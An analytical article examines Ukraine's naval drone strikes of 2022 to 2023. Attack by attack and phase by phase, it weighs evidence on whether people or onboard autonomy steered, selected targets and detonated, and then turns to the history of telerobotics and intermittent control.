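# Ukraine's naval drone strikes and meaningful human control: does intermittent human input count?

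## The naval drones and the question of control

Ukraine's naval drones are small, uncrewed boats that carry explosives. Since the autumn of 2022, Ukraine has sent them against Russian warships, harbours and the Kerch Bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea. The technical term is uncrewed surface vessel (USV), which covers any boat with nobody on board, whether a person steers it remotely, an onboard computer steers it, or they alternate. Writers disagree about how much of the steering people did in the Ukrainian attacks. Some treat the boats as autonomous weapons that received only intermittent human instructions, and cite the strikes as an early case of people losing control over the use of force. Others describe an operator steering from a screen the whole way.

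### Why Ukraine turned to explosive boats

Ukraine's navy was already very small at the start of 2022. It had lost nearly three quarters of its ships when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, according to the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian think tank that worked with the country's naval and special operations units. It lost most of the rest within days of the full-scale invasion. The navy scuttled its flagship, the frigate *Hetman Sahaidachny*, to prevent Russia from capturing it. Russian aircraft sank the patrol ship *Sloviansk* on 3 March, and Russian troops destroyed or captured the ships in the ports of the Sea of Azov as they advanced.

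Russia could then do much as it liked at sea. Its warships fired cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities and blockaded the ports through which Ukraine had shipped about 90% of its grain exports the year before. They also threatened a landing near Odesa, for which, by the count of Zablotskyi (2025), in *Remote warfare at sea*, Russia had gathered 13 large landing ships from three of its fleets. No ally could send warships to help, because Turkey had closed the straits into the Black Sea. (The closure hurt Russia too, since it could not bring in replacements.)

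Ukraine first gained relief in April 2022, when two Neptune anti-ship missiles fired from land sank the Russian flagship *Moskva* and the Russian navy pulled back from the north-western corner of the sea. But the missiles reached only about 300 kilometres. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) credits one of its brigadier generals, known by the call sign Hunter, with the idea for a longer-range weapon, a small explosive boat with a terminal for Starlink, the commercial satellite internet service, so that an operator on shore could command it from far beyond the horizon. According to Zablotskyi, the first prototypes were in the water by July 2022. On 29 October seven boats and nine aerial drones attacked the naval base at Sevastopol, reportedly damaging a frigate and a minesweeper, though Defense One (2024) notes that neither ship was lost.

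The naval analyst H I Sutton gives three reasons for using boats without crews in *Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine's Success in the Black Sea*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. A boat that does not have to come home can go twice as far on the same fuel. Without bunks and provisions, it can be small enough to be hard for a ship's radar to detect. And Ukraine was losing around ten boats for each ship it destroyed, so crewed missions would have been close to suicidal. These are reasons to take people off the boats, but they don't show whether anyone also meant to take people out of the decision to attack.

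### What the boats are

The best-known type is the Magura V5, which Ukraine's military intelligence service operates. It is 5.5 metres long, weighs about a tonne with its load and carries about 300 kilograms of explosive. It cruises at 22 knots (about 40 kilometres an hour) and can reach 42. Its range is around 800 kilometres, and the Snake Island Institute puts its price at about $273,000. Onboard cameras send video to the operator over a satellite link. The SBU has a heavier type, the Sea Baby. *Ukraine reveals ‘sea baby’ drones that could change the war with Russia* (Lukatsky and Gatopoulos, 2025) describes a demonstration of it in which the operators sat in a van in front of a bank of screens.

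At cruising speed, a Magura needs roughly 20 hours to cover its full range, nearly all of it open water where there may be nothing to decide except the course. At top speed, it crosses the last five kilometres to a ship in less than four minutes. If a human was "occasionally" in contact with the boat, the significance for control depends on whether the gaps fell during the long crossing or during those last minutes, which specialists call the terminal phase.

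### What the campaign did to the Black Sea Fleet

Estimates of the damage vary, partly because the sources count different things. British Defence Intelligence put the number of Russian naval vessels destroyed or damaged in the Black Sea at 25 or more (*British Defence Intelligence Update Ukraine 26 February 2026*, Kyiv Post, 2026). That total covers every kind of weapon and includes the *Moskva*. Axe (2026), in *The Battered Russian Black Sea Fleet*, counts only large ships and arrives at 20 out of 60. The SBU, which has an interest in the result, reports successful sea drone attacks on 11 vessels. Zablotskyi cites expert estimates that only 8 of 52 attacks succeeded in the year after the Sevastopol raid.

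The change in where Russian ships can go is easier to see than the number of hits. The fleet has left Sevastopol, its historic home port, for Novorossiysk on the eastern shore. In *The Changing Military Balance in the Black Sea*, Frolova and Yakymiak (2026) estimate that Russia now operates freely in about a quarter of the contested waters, mainly a strip some 25 kilometres wide along the Caucasus coast, and that seven of its twelve landing ships are destroyed, disabled or in long repair. They credit missiles and drones together and call the new balance temporary. Sutton adds that missed attacks and the threat of more also helped keep the fleet in port.

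The boats had help from other weapons in winning the sea, and the contest is not over. Cruise missiles heavily damaged several warships at Novorossiysk in September 2026, according to Gossrow's *Long Neptune Strike* (2026). Axe reports that as many as three of the fleet's ships were still able to fire 22 cruise missiles at Ukraine on 20 November. Ukraine has also begun using the boats in other waters. In November, it used seven of them in an attack on a Russian corvette docked in Libya, by President Zelenskyy's account in PBS News' *Zelenskyy hails Ukraine's attack on a Russian warship* (2026). Satellite images in Altman and Rogoway's *Ukraine’s Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea* (2026) show the ship capsized at its dock.

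### Autonomy by function

Three terms recur in arguments about such weapons. In remote operation, a person controls the machine from a distance. Automation means that the machine follows steps or rules fixed beforehand, while autonomy means that it adapts its actions to circumstances. Martyn (2025), in *Robotic Kraken*, a survey of uncrewed vessels, applies the distinction between automation and autonomy to navigation. An automated system follows a set route, while an autonomous one may leave the route temporarily, for example to avoid a collision or because it has lost communications. Martyn distinguishes this from autonomy in the use of any weapon on board.

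In a hypothetical mission, an operator enters a destination some way off an enemy harbour and turns to other work. The boat's computer steers autonomously, holding the course and returning to it after going around a fishing vessel. Near the harbour, the operator looks at the video, recognises a warship, takes over the steering and drives the boat into it. A person chose the target and carried out the attack, although a computer did the steering for most of the distance.

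In a second version, the operator marks the warship on the screen, and the computer keeps the boat pointed at it for the last stretch. Terminal guidance is now also autonomous, but the operator still chooses the ship. In a third, the computer compares the camera's images with stored images of warships and heads for whatever matches, so the machine selects the target. All three versions might look the same from the shore or from the deck of the ship under attack.

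For this reason, stating which task a machine performs without human input is more informative than calling the whole machine autonomous. This approach is called *autonomy by function*. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures that uses the drone war in Ukraine as one of its cases, makes the same distinction, stating that a weapon can navigate and guide itself to impact without deciding what to attack.

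In the debate on autonomous weapons, the two most important tasks, called the *critical functions*, are selecting a target and applying force to it. A boat that finds its own way across the Black Sea has performed neither. This distinction is less clear in practice. If a second vessel crosses in front of the marked warship, the computer meant to keep the boat on its target has to distinguish the two hulls, and a mistake amounts to selecting a new target that no person chose.

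Another set of terms describes the human's role. With a *human in the loop*, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves that strike. With a *human on the loop*, the weapon can proceed alone, but a person can veto what it does; *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes this as the ability to override the machine. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody has any part in the strike once the weapon is active. These labels also work best when applied to one function at a time. The operator in the first version of the imagined mission was on the loop for the crossing, provided the link held, and in the loop for the attack. The labels leave out how much the person knew, so someone who approves a strike from a frozen image several minutes old is "in the loop", just like someone who approves it from a sharp live picture.

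### The call for meaningful human control

The word "meaningful" was meant to fill roughly that gap. In April 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 published *Killer Robots*, a critique of British policy on autonomous weapons, which argued for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control (MHC). Article 36's director at the time, Thomas Nash, said in IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* that giving a machine the power "to decide who lives or dies" crosses a moral line. The group wants to protect the people at risk, and it also wants human beings to reason legally and morally about each attack. Martyn adds that human control protects accountability, since without a responsible human a commander could blame the manufacturer when something goes wrong. As the phrase spread, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people had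 begun to use it without saying whether they meant control over a weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Definitions still differ, and states continue to discuss the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty on weapons of particular concern.

### The claim about the Ukrainian boats

Early descriptions of the boats differed on how autonomous they were. Marine Technology News' *Uncrewed Boats Are Changing the Way Wars Are Fought at Sea* (2023), which The Conversation also carried, called the boats at Sevastopol "self-driving". It also questioned "the reliability and timeliness of human oversight" when autonomous systems operate hundreds of nautical miles away. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) calls the Ukrainian boats "semi-autonomous". According to *Ukraine Develops Aquatic Drones*,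 a group of Maguras can surround a ship autonomously while human operators set off the explosives, which would leave humans in control of the use of force but not the approach.

Descriptions like these can be combined into the claim at issue, which is that the boats had onboard autonomy and received only occasional updates from humans, and that the strikes are therefore a precedent for the loss of meaningful human control.

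Other accounts contradict its premises. Sutton writes that satellite links allowed "human-in-the-loop navigation and targeting throughout the entire mission", and describes automation as something Ukraine was still exploring. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Swarm at Sea* has "Autonomous Naval Drones" in its subtitle but describes the systems as "not fully autonomous" and says that several people operate the boats of a so-called swarm together. The boats' equipment is consistent with both sides. Zablotskyi describes the Magura V5 as having automatic navigation and being able to transmit three video streams at once, so the same boat could run alone for hours or have a person watching it throughout.

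The claim also joins together three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

Establishing what happened requires evidence from witnesses, footage and wreckage. Each strike has to be examined separately, because the boats and their communication links changed between 2022 and 2023. For each strike, there are three separate questions about control: who steered, who picked the ship, and whether anyone could still call off the attack in its last minutes.

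Even if every witness agreed on what happened, that would not settle whether occasional input amounts to control. Suppose an operator sent only two messages in twenty hours. If the last one came ten minutes before impact and singled out a particular warship at its mooring, the operator decided a good deal. If it came ten hours before impact and named only a stretch of sea, the operator decided much less. The number of messages is the same in both cases, so assessing control requires knowing what the operator decided with each message, what the operator knew when sending it, and what the boat could do on its own afterwards. It also requires a standard of meaningful control to judge those facts against.

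What the strikes mean for other weapons depends on the kind of precedent being considered. The strikes may have shown engineers and navies that this way of attacking works. Whether they also showed that governments accept attacks with limited human involvement is a separate question, as is whether lessons from boats that ram warships apply to weapons that search for people on land.

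## How the boats were steered in the strikes of 2022 and 2023

Most of what outsiders know about the steering comes from the SBU and military intelligence, which ran the boats. Their officers spoke to journalists months after most of the attacks, usually under call signs, and chose which footage to hand over. They had good reason to play up their pilots' skill, and no log of the commands sent between shore and boat is public. A little evidence doesn't depend on them, such as a boat that turned up on a Russian-held beach. The Russian defence ministry has also described several attacks, mostly to deny that they did serious damage.

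Zablotskyi cites 52 attacks for the first year, but detailed accounts of how the boats were controlled exist for perhaps half a dozen attacks, most of them successful. A boat that lost its link and sank in the middle of the Black Sea is unlikely to have been reported. Operators may therefore have usually had less control than the known cases suggest.

### The failed mission of September 2022

Ukraine first tried to attack Sevastopol with the boats on the night of 16–17 September 2022. *Sea drones, Elon Musk, and high-precision missiles* (2024) gives the fullest account, for which the Ukrainian newspaper Ukrainska Pravda interviewed people who had been in the command bunker. Vasyl Maliuk, the head of the SBU, and Vice Admiral Oleksii Neizhpapa, the commander of the navy, followed the boats from there. These were early models, and some sank or blew up by themselves. Five got closer, each carrying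 108 kilograms of TNT. The link to them failed when they were 70 kilometres from the frigate *Admiral Makarov*, with an hour or an hour and a half still to travel.

The team tried to turn the boats around, and two returned. Zablotskyi reports that Russian aircraft shot down one of the others and that another lost control and ran aground near Sevastopol, which leaves one boat unaccounted for.

A boat turned up on a beach just outside Sevastopol on 21 September. H I Sutton's analysis of photographs of it for Naval News, *Ukraine's New Weapon To Strike Russian Navy In Sevastopol*, identifies a camera and infrared sensor on a mast, probably the main means of steering, and a flat antenna behind them. According to The Maritime Executive's *Mysterious Uncrewed Vessel Washes Up in Russian-Occupied Crimea* (2022), analysts thought the antenna might be a satellite link for remote control. Russian social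 media posts suggested that two boats were on the shore, which might account for the missing one. StrategyPage's *Surface Forces* (2022) suggests instead that the boat was unarmed and on reconnaissance, but the place and date fit the failed attack well. The Russians towed it out to sea and blew it up. Its equipment suits a boat steered by someone watching a screen, though photographs of the outside can't rule out steering software inside the hull.

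It is unclear from the accounts how the two boats returned. If the link was dead, the team had no obvious way to order them back. Perhaps contact resumed for a while, or the boats had a second channel, or a program on board took them home. Such a program would be a simple case of *lost-link behaviour*, which is what a weapon does when contact with its operator ends. No boat carried on and attacked alone, although the target was in port and the boats were already most of the way there. Either the boats couldn't finish an attack without a person, or the team had not set them up to do so.

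People still argue about why the link failed. A member of the Ukrainian team told Ukrainska Pravda that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, had disabled the satellites. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk initially supported this, saying Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been active. He said the Ukrainian side had made an emergency request for coverage all the way to Sevastopol, which he refused because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023).

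Isaacson then retracted his account. In a post quoted in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*, he wrote that the Ukrainians had wrongly thought coverage reached Crimea. The Washington Post, which had printed an extract from the book, wrote in a correction that Musk had "already disabled" coverage within 100 kilometres of the coast before the attack began, as quoted in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*. This differs from Musk's own account, in which coverage there had never been on. The distances don't quite match either, because a boat 70 kilometres from Sevastopol would already have crossed a 100-kilometre line, though people in a bunker in the middle of the night may have been vague about distances.

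In either version, the operators depended on a network whose limits a private company had set, and they seem not to have known where those limits were. The team decided that future boats needed several ways to communicate, and by January 2024 the latest model had three, according to Ukrainska Pravda.

### Sevastopol, 29 October 2022

The boats returned six weeks later. Maliuk later said that the SBU had devised the plan and carried it out with the navy, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU Head Maliuk reveals details of Crimean bridge explosion and October attack*. Ukrainska Pravda again gives an account from inside the bunker.

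Four boats headed directly for Sevastopol and three for the waters to the south, where the *Makarov* was outside the harbour. One of the three struck the frigate on its right side and, by this account, knocked out half of its engines. The other two chased it towards the coast, but the waves were too high for them to catch it.

Meanwhile, boats from the harbour group were pushing into Striletska Bay, west of the main harbour. A searchlight came on and the Russians opened fire from the shore. Then the minesweeper *Ivan Golubets* appeared in front of one of the boats. According to the newspaper's shorter version, *Vice Admiral personally operated uncrewed vessels in first remote maritime operation* (Romaniuk and Romanenko, 2024), the operators saw the ship on the screen and "immediately received the command to attack". The boat hit the ship with its 108 kilograms of explosive. Other boats hit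 an oil facility at about the same time. In the confusion, Russian coastal guns fired on the *Makarov* as it came in for shelter, and the frigate fired back to identify itself.

The remaining boats broke through into the main bay, and the Russians switched on their electronic warfare equipment. The GPS signal vanished and there was "little to no drone communication", which left only what the newspaper calls the boats' "direct optical channel" to navigate by. Neizhpapa, who grew up in Sevastopol and had served there, then took over directing "every metre" of the passage. One boat went to the southern bay, one to the northern bay and one to the oil harbour. Romaniuk and Romanenko add that a boat got between two warships, the *Ladny* and the *Admiral Essen*, and slightly damaged both.

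The attack on the *Ivan Golubets* is the most informative about human control. The operators did not expect to find the ship, so the boat's instructions can't have named it as the target. They recognised it, someone senior ordered an attack, and the attack followed at once. On this evidence, people selected the target while looking at it and ordered the use of force themselves.

What happened in the main bay is harder to interpret. "Direct optical channel" most likely means the picture from the boats' cameras. Without GPS, the team could no longer read a boat's position off a map, but someone who knew the shoreline could recognise it. Yet the picture had to reach the bunker somehow, and instructions had to get back, so "little to no" communication cannot have meant none. Perhaps the picture came through in fragments, and Neizhpapa filled in the rest from memory. If so, this was the part of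 the raid in which human input really was intermittent. It happened because the Russians were jamming the boats, and the people in the bunker responded by getting more involved, not less. (The headline has Neizhpapa operating the boats "personally", which might mean holding the controls or standing behind the person who did.)

Parts of the newspaper's account are doubtful. Its description of Neizhpapa's role comes from one unnamed member of the team. The number of boats adds up only if the two that followed the *Makarov* later joined the others in the harbour, which the newspaper doesn't report. The newspaper also seems to exaggerate the damage. Shukla, Marquardt and Tarasova note in *Rare access to Ukraine's sea drones*, a CNN report from July 2023, that nobody gave real proof of damage to the *Makarov* and that the frigate later reappeared without any major sign of it. The Russian ministry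 claimed to have destroyed all seven boats and reported minor damage to the *Ivan Golubets* and a floating barrier.

Video from the boats supports part of the story. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that works out where war footage was filmed, examined it at the time. Charter 97's *USV Impacted On Vessel And Exploded* (2022) reports that one recording stops when the boat seems to hit the frigate, and that another shows the attack on the *Ivan Golubets*. An exploding boat destroys any recording on board, so these pictures must have reached the Ukrainians before the explosion. Someone could therefore watch the video from at least some of the boats almost until impact, but this doesn't prove that commands were still reaching the boats.

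The boats' movements also suggest that people were steering them. The War Zone's *Ukraine Unleashes Mass Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack On Russia's Black Sea Fleet* describes one boat racing through heavy machine-gun fire and narrowly missing a patrol boat. Its analysts wrote that day that the method of control was unclear but looked like a person steering from beyond the horizon. They argued that a boat with nobody steering it could hit a stationary target but could not make "dynamic maneuvering attacks like these". They also considered the possibility that the boats crossed the sea by GPS and pilots near the harbour took over for the attack. The accounts from the bunker describe people directing the boats from far away and mention no pilots near Sevastopol.

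### The Ivan Khurs, May 2023

Military intelligence began using its own boats the following spring. The commander of Group 13, the unit that operates the Maguras, named the reconnaissance ship *Ivan Khurs* as the boats' first target, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025). Three boats attacked it on 24 May 2023. By the Russian account, the attack took place about 145 kilometres north-east of the Bosporus, which would be some 320 kilometres from the nearest Ukrainian-held coast.

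Russia said that the ship's guns had destroyed all three boats, and released a video of one exploding. A second video, filmed by a boat's own camera, appeared the next day. The War Zone's *Drone Boat's View Of Supposed Attack On Russian Ship Emerges* describes the boat racing towards the ship under fire and getting within a few feet of the stern before the picture cuts out. Ukraine's defence ministry posted the same clip. Ukraine's state broadcaster cited unnamed military sources who said that the hull was damaged and crew members were injured, but no outside source has confirmed this. Task & Purpose could not tell how the attack ended.

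The clip is useful mainly because the boat was so far beyond the horizon that a pilot on the Ukrainian coast could not have received its picture by direct radio. The picture had to come by satellite or through a relay, and it kept coming until the boat was almost touching the ship. But the clip lasts only about 15 seconds, which covers the last 330 metres at 80 kilometres an hour, roughly the boat's top speed. It doesn't show how three small boats found one ship in open water, or whether a person or a program had been steering before then. No operator has given an account of this attack comparable to those from the bunker at Sevastopol.

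### The Kerch Bridge, July 2023

The SBU has disclosed more about its attack on the Kerch Bridge on 17 July 2023 than about any other, largely through a television documentary that aired that November. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Security Service disclosed drone operations in the Crimean Bridge attack* reports that the operators sat in Kyiv, more than 900 kilometres from the bridge. They used the SBU's own communication system, independent of Starlink, according to Euromaidan Press' *SBU unveils new details of marine drone attack on Crimean Bridge* (2023).

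People chose the target. The SBU spent months preparing to attack the bridge, and even studied a Russian tourist's video to find its weak points. The relevant questions are which decisions people still had to make while the boats were on their way, and how well the boats carried out those decisions.

Five Sea Babies set out, two ahead as scouts and three behind. When the control centre detected a Russian fighter jet, it changed the boats' course. Then the *Admiral Essen* appeared, and the team in Kyiv was tempted to attack it because the frigate could fire missiles at Ukrainian cities. The two leading boats passed about a kilometre and a half from it and kept going because the "supreme commander" had set a clear task, as Maliuk put it in Militarnyi's *Security Service of Ukraine Unveils Footage of Crimean Bridge Attack*. The other three, which according to Militarnyi no longer had enough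 fuel to reach the bridge, went after the frigate. They failed to catch it, and the SBU made them self-destruct off Yalta so that Russia would not capture them.

The two remaining boats reached the bridge shortly before three in the morning. The first was meant to hit a pillar of the railway section but missed, even though its operator was present the whole time. Euromaidan Press attributes the miss to a communication delay. According to Militarnyi, the boat went past the pillar and the team decided to turn it around and hit a pillar of the road section instead. In the Kyiv Post report on the film, the SBU general Hunter mentions only a "course deviation". These explanations are compatible. A boat doing 80 kilometres an hour covers about 22 metres a second, so even a short delay between the picture, the pilot's reaction and the boat's response would be enough to make it miss a pillar.

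Accounts of the second boat conflict. Euromaidan Press reports that it was heading for a railway support beneath a passing train when the team realised that the train carried nothing flammable and redirected the boat. Militarnyi reports that it hit a railway pillar while the train was above. Security camera footage that CNN (2023) obtained from SBU sources shows a blast hitting the railway section about five minutes after the one on the road. The boat may have hit a different railway support from the one it was first aimed at, which would reconcile the accounts. If Euromaidan Press is right about the train, someone looked at it, judged its cargo and changed the boat's aim in the last moments of the attack, which is very fine control, though the decision was based on how much would burn.

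CNN also received video of the pilot's screen just before impact. Epstein, in Business Insider, describes it as the view from a thermal camera on the boat. As at Sevastopol, the video is good evidence that a person could see the target until the end of the attack.

The attack killed two civilians, according to Russian officials. The reports of the film discuss the train but not what the operators knew about traffic on the road. A camera close to the water might show a pillar clearly but give a poor view of the road above it. The operators could have fully controlled where the boat went while knowing little about who was on the bridge.

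### Novorossiysk and the SIG, August 2023

When the operators set out to attack Novorossiysk on the night of 3–4 August 2023, they had no particular ship to hit. The SBU used a new boat, the Mamai, which is faster than the Sea Baby and carries a smaller charge. Ukrainska Pravda reports that the crew spotted a tanker on the way and asked whether they could treat it as a target. The head of the mission answered "No tankers!", because hitting one in neutral waters would make Ukraine look like a terrorist, and said that the target was the port, where they might be lucky.

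The head of the mission described a video of the operators in the bunker shouting that the ship on the screen was "definitely military" and that they should strike. The ship was the *Olenegorsky Gornyak*, a landing ship that CNN thought might have had a hundred people on board. The drone boat damaged it badly, but it didn't sink because it was close enough to port to be towed.

An order to go to a port and look for something is about as loose as an order to search a stretch of sea. A machine given that order would have had to choose the ship itself. Here people made the choice, using a live picture. The exchange about the tanker also shows that operators were paying attention in the middle of the crossing and that a superior could say no. The account comes from the person who ran the mission, and it makes the SBU look both careful and lucky.

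A day later, another Mamai hit the SIG, a tanker under sanctions that had been supplying fuel to the Russian military. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) has claimed the strike, including on its own website, but has not said publicly who steered the boat or who identified the ship. Ukrainska Pravda covers the strike in a single sentence, which calls the SIG an "absolutely legitimate target".

The gap is unfortunate because identification mattered most in this case. A warship looks different from a tanker, but the tanker that the crew had to leave alone and the one that the SBU attacked the next day may have looked much the same on camera. Ukraine considered the SIG a target because of whom it worked for, which must have come from intelligence. It is unknown whether an operator then checked that the ship on the screen was the right one.

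### Ships that nobody picked

For most of the year's other attacks, such as two on the patrol ship *Vasily Bykov*, the published accounts give the date and the ship but not how the boats were controlled. Ukrainska Pravda credits Sea Babies with destroying the corvette *Samum*, the patrol ship *Pavel Derzhavin*, a rescue tug and the *Vladimir Kozitsky* in four incidents that autumn. Zablotskyi, however, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes that these ships hit mines the boats had laid off Sevastopol and were damaged but not destroyed.

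If so, people decided where to put the mines and perhaps steered the boats that carried them, but nobody chose those four ships. The mines lie on the bottom and go off when a vessel passes, a technology much older than naval drones. The four strikes would be the clearest cases in the campaign of a weapon hitting a target that no person selected. A full record of what the boats did in 2023 has to include the mines, though people who describe the boats as autonomous weapons don't usually have mines in mind.

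### Who steered during the crossing

The strikes provide more evidence of how the boats were steered in the last few minutes than during the many hours of the crossing. The best witnesses to the crossing are the Magura pilots, who have spoken to several foreign reporters.

In February 2024, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign "13" explained to CNN how the boats are steered (Ataman, Pleitgen and Tarasova-Markina, *A Ukrainian pilot outlines how drones powered by jet skis sunk a Russian warship*). The pilot said the unit can program the boats in advance for the long journey across the Black Sea, which a pilot constantly monitors, and that the final run is "often controlled manually". At a demonstration, the reporters watched a boat make tight turns at speed on autopilot.

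This is the strongest evidence for onboard autonomy, but it needs careful reading. The autopilot steers, or can steer, while a person watches and can intervene, which is close to what engineers call supervisory control. Neither "autonomous" nor "remote-controlled" describes this well. The word "often" implies that some final runs were not manual, but nobody has said what happened in those. The boat might have held a straight course set by a pilot or locked on to something by itself, and a person would have had much less control in the second case.

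Other descriptions mostly agree. Clark writes in *Sea Drones in the Russia-Ukraine War Inspire New Tactics*, published in IEEE Spectrum, that groups of Maguras "likely" travel autonomously to a place near the target, where operators wait for a good moment and attack by remote control and video. According to Sutton's RUSI commentary, Ukraine was still exploring automation of the "last mile" of an attack, where jamming might cut the link. According to the BBC's *Ukraine war*, which includes a March 2024 interview with the Group 13 commander, an operation can last for days and the operators have to concentrate the whole time. The commander said that they steer by the enemy's tracer rounds, which show where the fire is coming from and which way to dodge. The commander admitted that Russian jamming can interrupt the signal but said, without explaining how, that the boats can overcome it.

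All of this concerns military intelligence's boats, and most of it dates from 2024. The SBU's boats carried out the attacks on Sevastopol, the bridge and Novorossiysk, and no SBU pilot has described an autopilot in this detail. There are hints that people did much of the navigating in 2022. According to Ukrainska Pravda, the navy's advisers taught the first operators how to handle storms and plot routes from old pilot charts. An operator would need the routes even with an autopilot, but the storm lessons suggest that someone was at the controls in bad weather.

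The controls look similar in every description. The pilot whom Shukla and colleagues met in July 2023 had a case with a monitor, levers and joysticks, and covered switches with labels such as "blast". The commander showed the BBC a red switch for "manual detonation". But an operator may not need to use it. Zablotskyi describes the first boats as having contact detonators in the bow, which set off the charge when the boat hit a hull. Detonation was probably the most automatic step in many of the strikes, much as it is for a torpedo, and it came after a person had decided what to hit.

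### Where the word "autonomous" came from

The Russian defence ministry called the boats autonomous within hours of the October raid. The War Zone translated its description as "seven autonomous maritime drones", while Meduza's *Largest drone strike on Russia since the start of the war* (2022) has "autonomous marine unmanned devices". Ukrainian media repeated the phrase the same day. *Explosions in Sevastopol* (Petrenko, 2022), for instance, put it in quotation marks and attributed it to the Russians.

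The ministry appears to have used "autonomous" loosely, to mean that nobody was on board. It could not see into the Ukrainian control room, and elsewhere in the same statement it called the boats simply "marine unmanned vehicles".

Others soon used the word in a stronger sense. In November 2022 StrategyPage called the boats "autonomous surface vessels" and said they had software for autonomous one-way attacks. It gave no source for the claim about the software, and added that a remote human controller could operate the boat. Even specialists used the term loosely. RUSI's *Ukraine's Uncrewed Raid on Sevastopol and the Future of War at Sea*, by the naval analyst Sidharth Kaushal, refers to "autonomous capabilities" in its introduction, then calls the boats relatively simple and compares them with the remotely operated ones that the Houthis used against a Saudi frigate in 2017.

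The Magura's name is usually written out as Maritime Autonomous Guard Unmanned Robotic Apparatus, which has probably added to confusion about the boat's autonomy. The BBC reports that the boat is named after a Slavic goddess of war, so the longer version may well have been made up to fit the letters. Whatever its origin, the name is poor evidence of how the boat chooses its targets.

Translation may also have caused confusion about the boats' autonomy. In Russian and Ukrainian, the word for autonomy is also a naval term for how long a vessel can stay at sea without resupply. StrategyPage and Zablotskyi both give the boats an endurance of 60 hours. If that line of a specification sheet is translated as "autonomy: 60 hours", it sounds like two and a half days without human control, when it may only refer to fuel and batteries. This would be an easy mistake to make, but it is impossible to say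 how many writers made it.

Some claims about the boats' autonomy became stronger as they were retold. *Ukraine Develops Aquatic Drones* states that Maguras can surround a ship autonomously, a claim that comes from a summary of Clark's article. Clark had supposed only that the boats travelled by themselves to somewhere near the target, and left the rest to the operators. The summary also repeats speculation that an underwater drone, the Marichka, would find enemy vessels automatically and explode on a manual command, "like the surface models". That comparison implies that the surface boats also search for ships automatically.

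The known strikes suggest that people found the ships, at least at Sevastopol and Novorossiysk, while contact alone could set off the explosion. In December 2025 the Group 13 commander said in AP's *As sea drones force Russia to retreat* (2025) that finding targets was by then "part operator, part AI", and that boats that search independently were still to come. This makes automatic search in 2022 and 2023 even less likely.

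### The evidence by phase

The table sorts the evidence by stage of attack. It leaves out the mines, which need no operator once they are in the water.

| Phase | Evidence for human or machine control | Quality of the evidence | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | Maguras could follow a programmed route while a pilot watched (Ataman and colleagues). SBU operators noticed a tanker on the way to Novorossiysk and asked about it (Ukrainska Pravda). | Fair for Maguras in early 2024, thin for the SBU's boats and for 2022 | How much of each crossing the autopilot steered, and how often contact lapsed |
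| Search | Operators looked for ships on video at Novorossiysk. The *Ivan Golubets* appeared on a screen at Sevastopol. | Fair for those two attacks, poor for the rest | How the boats found the *Ivan Khurs*, and whether any software pointed out ships |
| Target choice | Officers ordered the attack on the *Ivan Golubets* and refused one on a tanker. The SBU chose the bridge months ahead. | Fairly good, but every detailed account is Ukrainian | Who identified the SIG, and how |
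| Terminal phase | Video from the *Makarov*, *Ivan Khurs* and bridge attacks runs almost to impact. A pilot said that people "often" steered the final run by hand. | Good that pictures reached the operators, weaker that commands reached the boats | The length of delays and gaps, and what steered when the final run was not manual |
| Detonation | The first boats had contact detonators. Later consoles had a manual switch. | Good on the equipment, poor on its use | Whether contact or a command set off each charge |

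The claim of onboard autonomy holds up for navigation, but the evidence doesn't support it for choosing ships. By early 2024 at the latest, Maguras could cross the sea on autopilot, and some of the boats in the 2023 attacks may have done so too. In the attacks with detailed accounts, people chose the ships, and at Sevastopol and Novorossiysk they did so with the ship in view.

The pilots describe watching the whole way, so "only occasional updates" does not describe how they meant to work. But contact sometimes failed close to the target. It failed 70 kilometres from the *Makarov* in September 2022 and inside the bay at Sevastopol in October, and a delay disrupted it at the bridge pillar the following July. Defenders put jammers around what they want to protect, so the link is most likely to have trouble there. Contact was probably best on the open sea, when the operators had little to decide,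 and worst in the minutes when they most needed to see and steer.

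## What intermittent human input means in telerobotics

Engineers were studying intermittent human control of distant machines long before Ukraine built its naval drones, and much of the early work was for the Moon. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to travel there and back, so someone on Earth steering a mechanical arm on the lunar surface would see the result of each command at least that much later. Some researchers had supposed that this delay would make the job impossible.

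In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, Ferrell (1965) put an artificial delay between people's controls and the device they were operating. Most of them, unprompted, adopted a slow but effective "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a movement, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next one.

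Move-and-wait depends on the object staying put while the operator waits, as a rock on the Moon or a bridge pillar does but a warship under way does not. The SBU's team could turn its boat around for a second try after the first miss at Kerch because its target was a bridge pillar.

Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer at the remote site to make limited decisions while people supervised it from a distance. The person would say what to do, and the computer would make the quick corrections. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Robotics*, notes that this helps even without a communication delay, whenever the machine has to react faster than a distant human can. Holding a small boat on course in a swell requires such reactions. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied the idea to underwater vehicles that search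 for and recover objects. They already called such machines "semiautonomous", the word some writers later used for the Ukrainian boats.

*Telerobotics* is the usual name for the whole field. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, describes a spectrum from direct control to *supervisory control*. In direct control, the user controls the robot's motion without automatic help. In supervisory control, the user gives only high-level commands, and the robot needs considerable intelligence or autonomy to carry them out.

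### Commands and pictures

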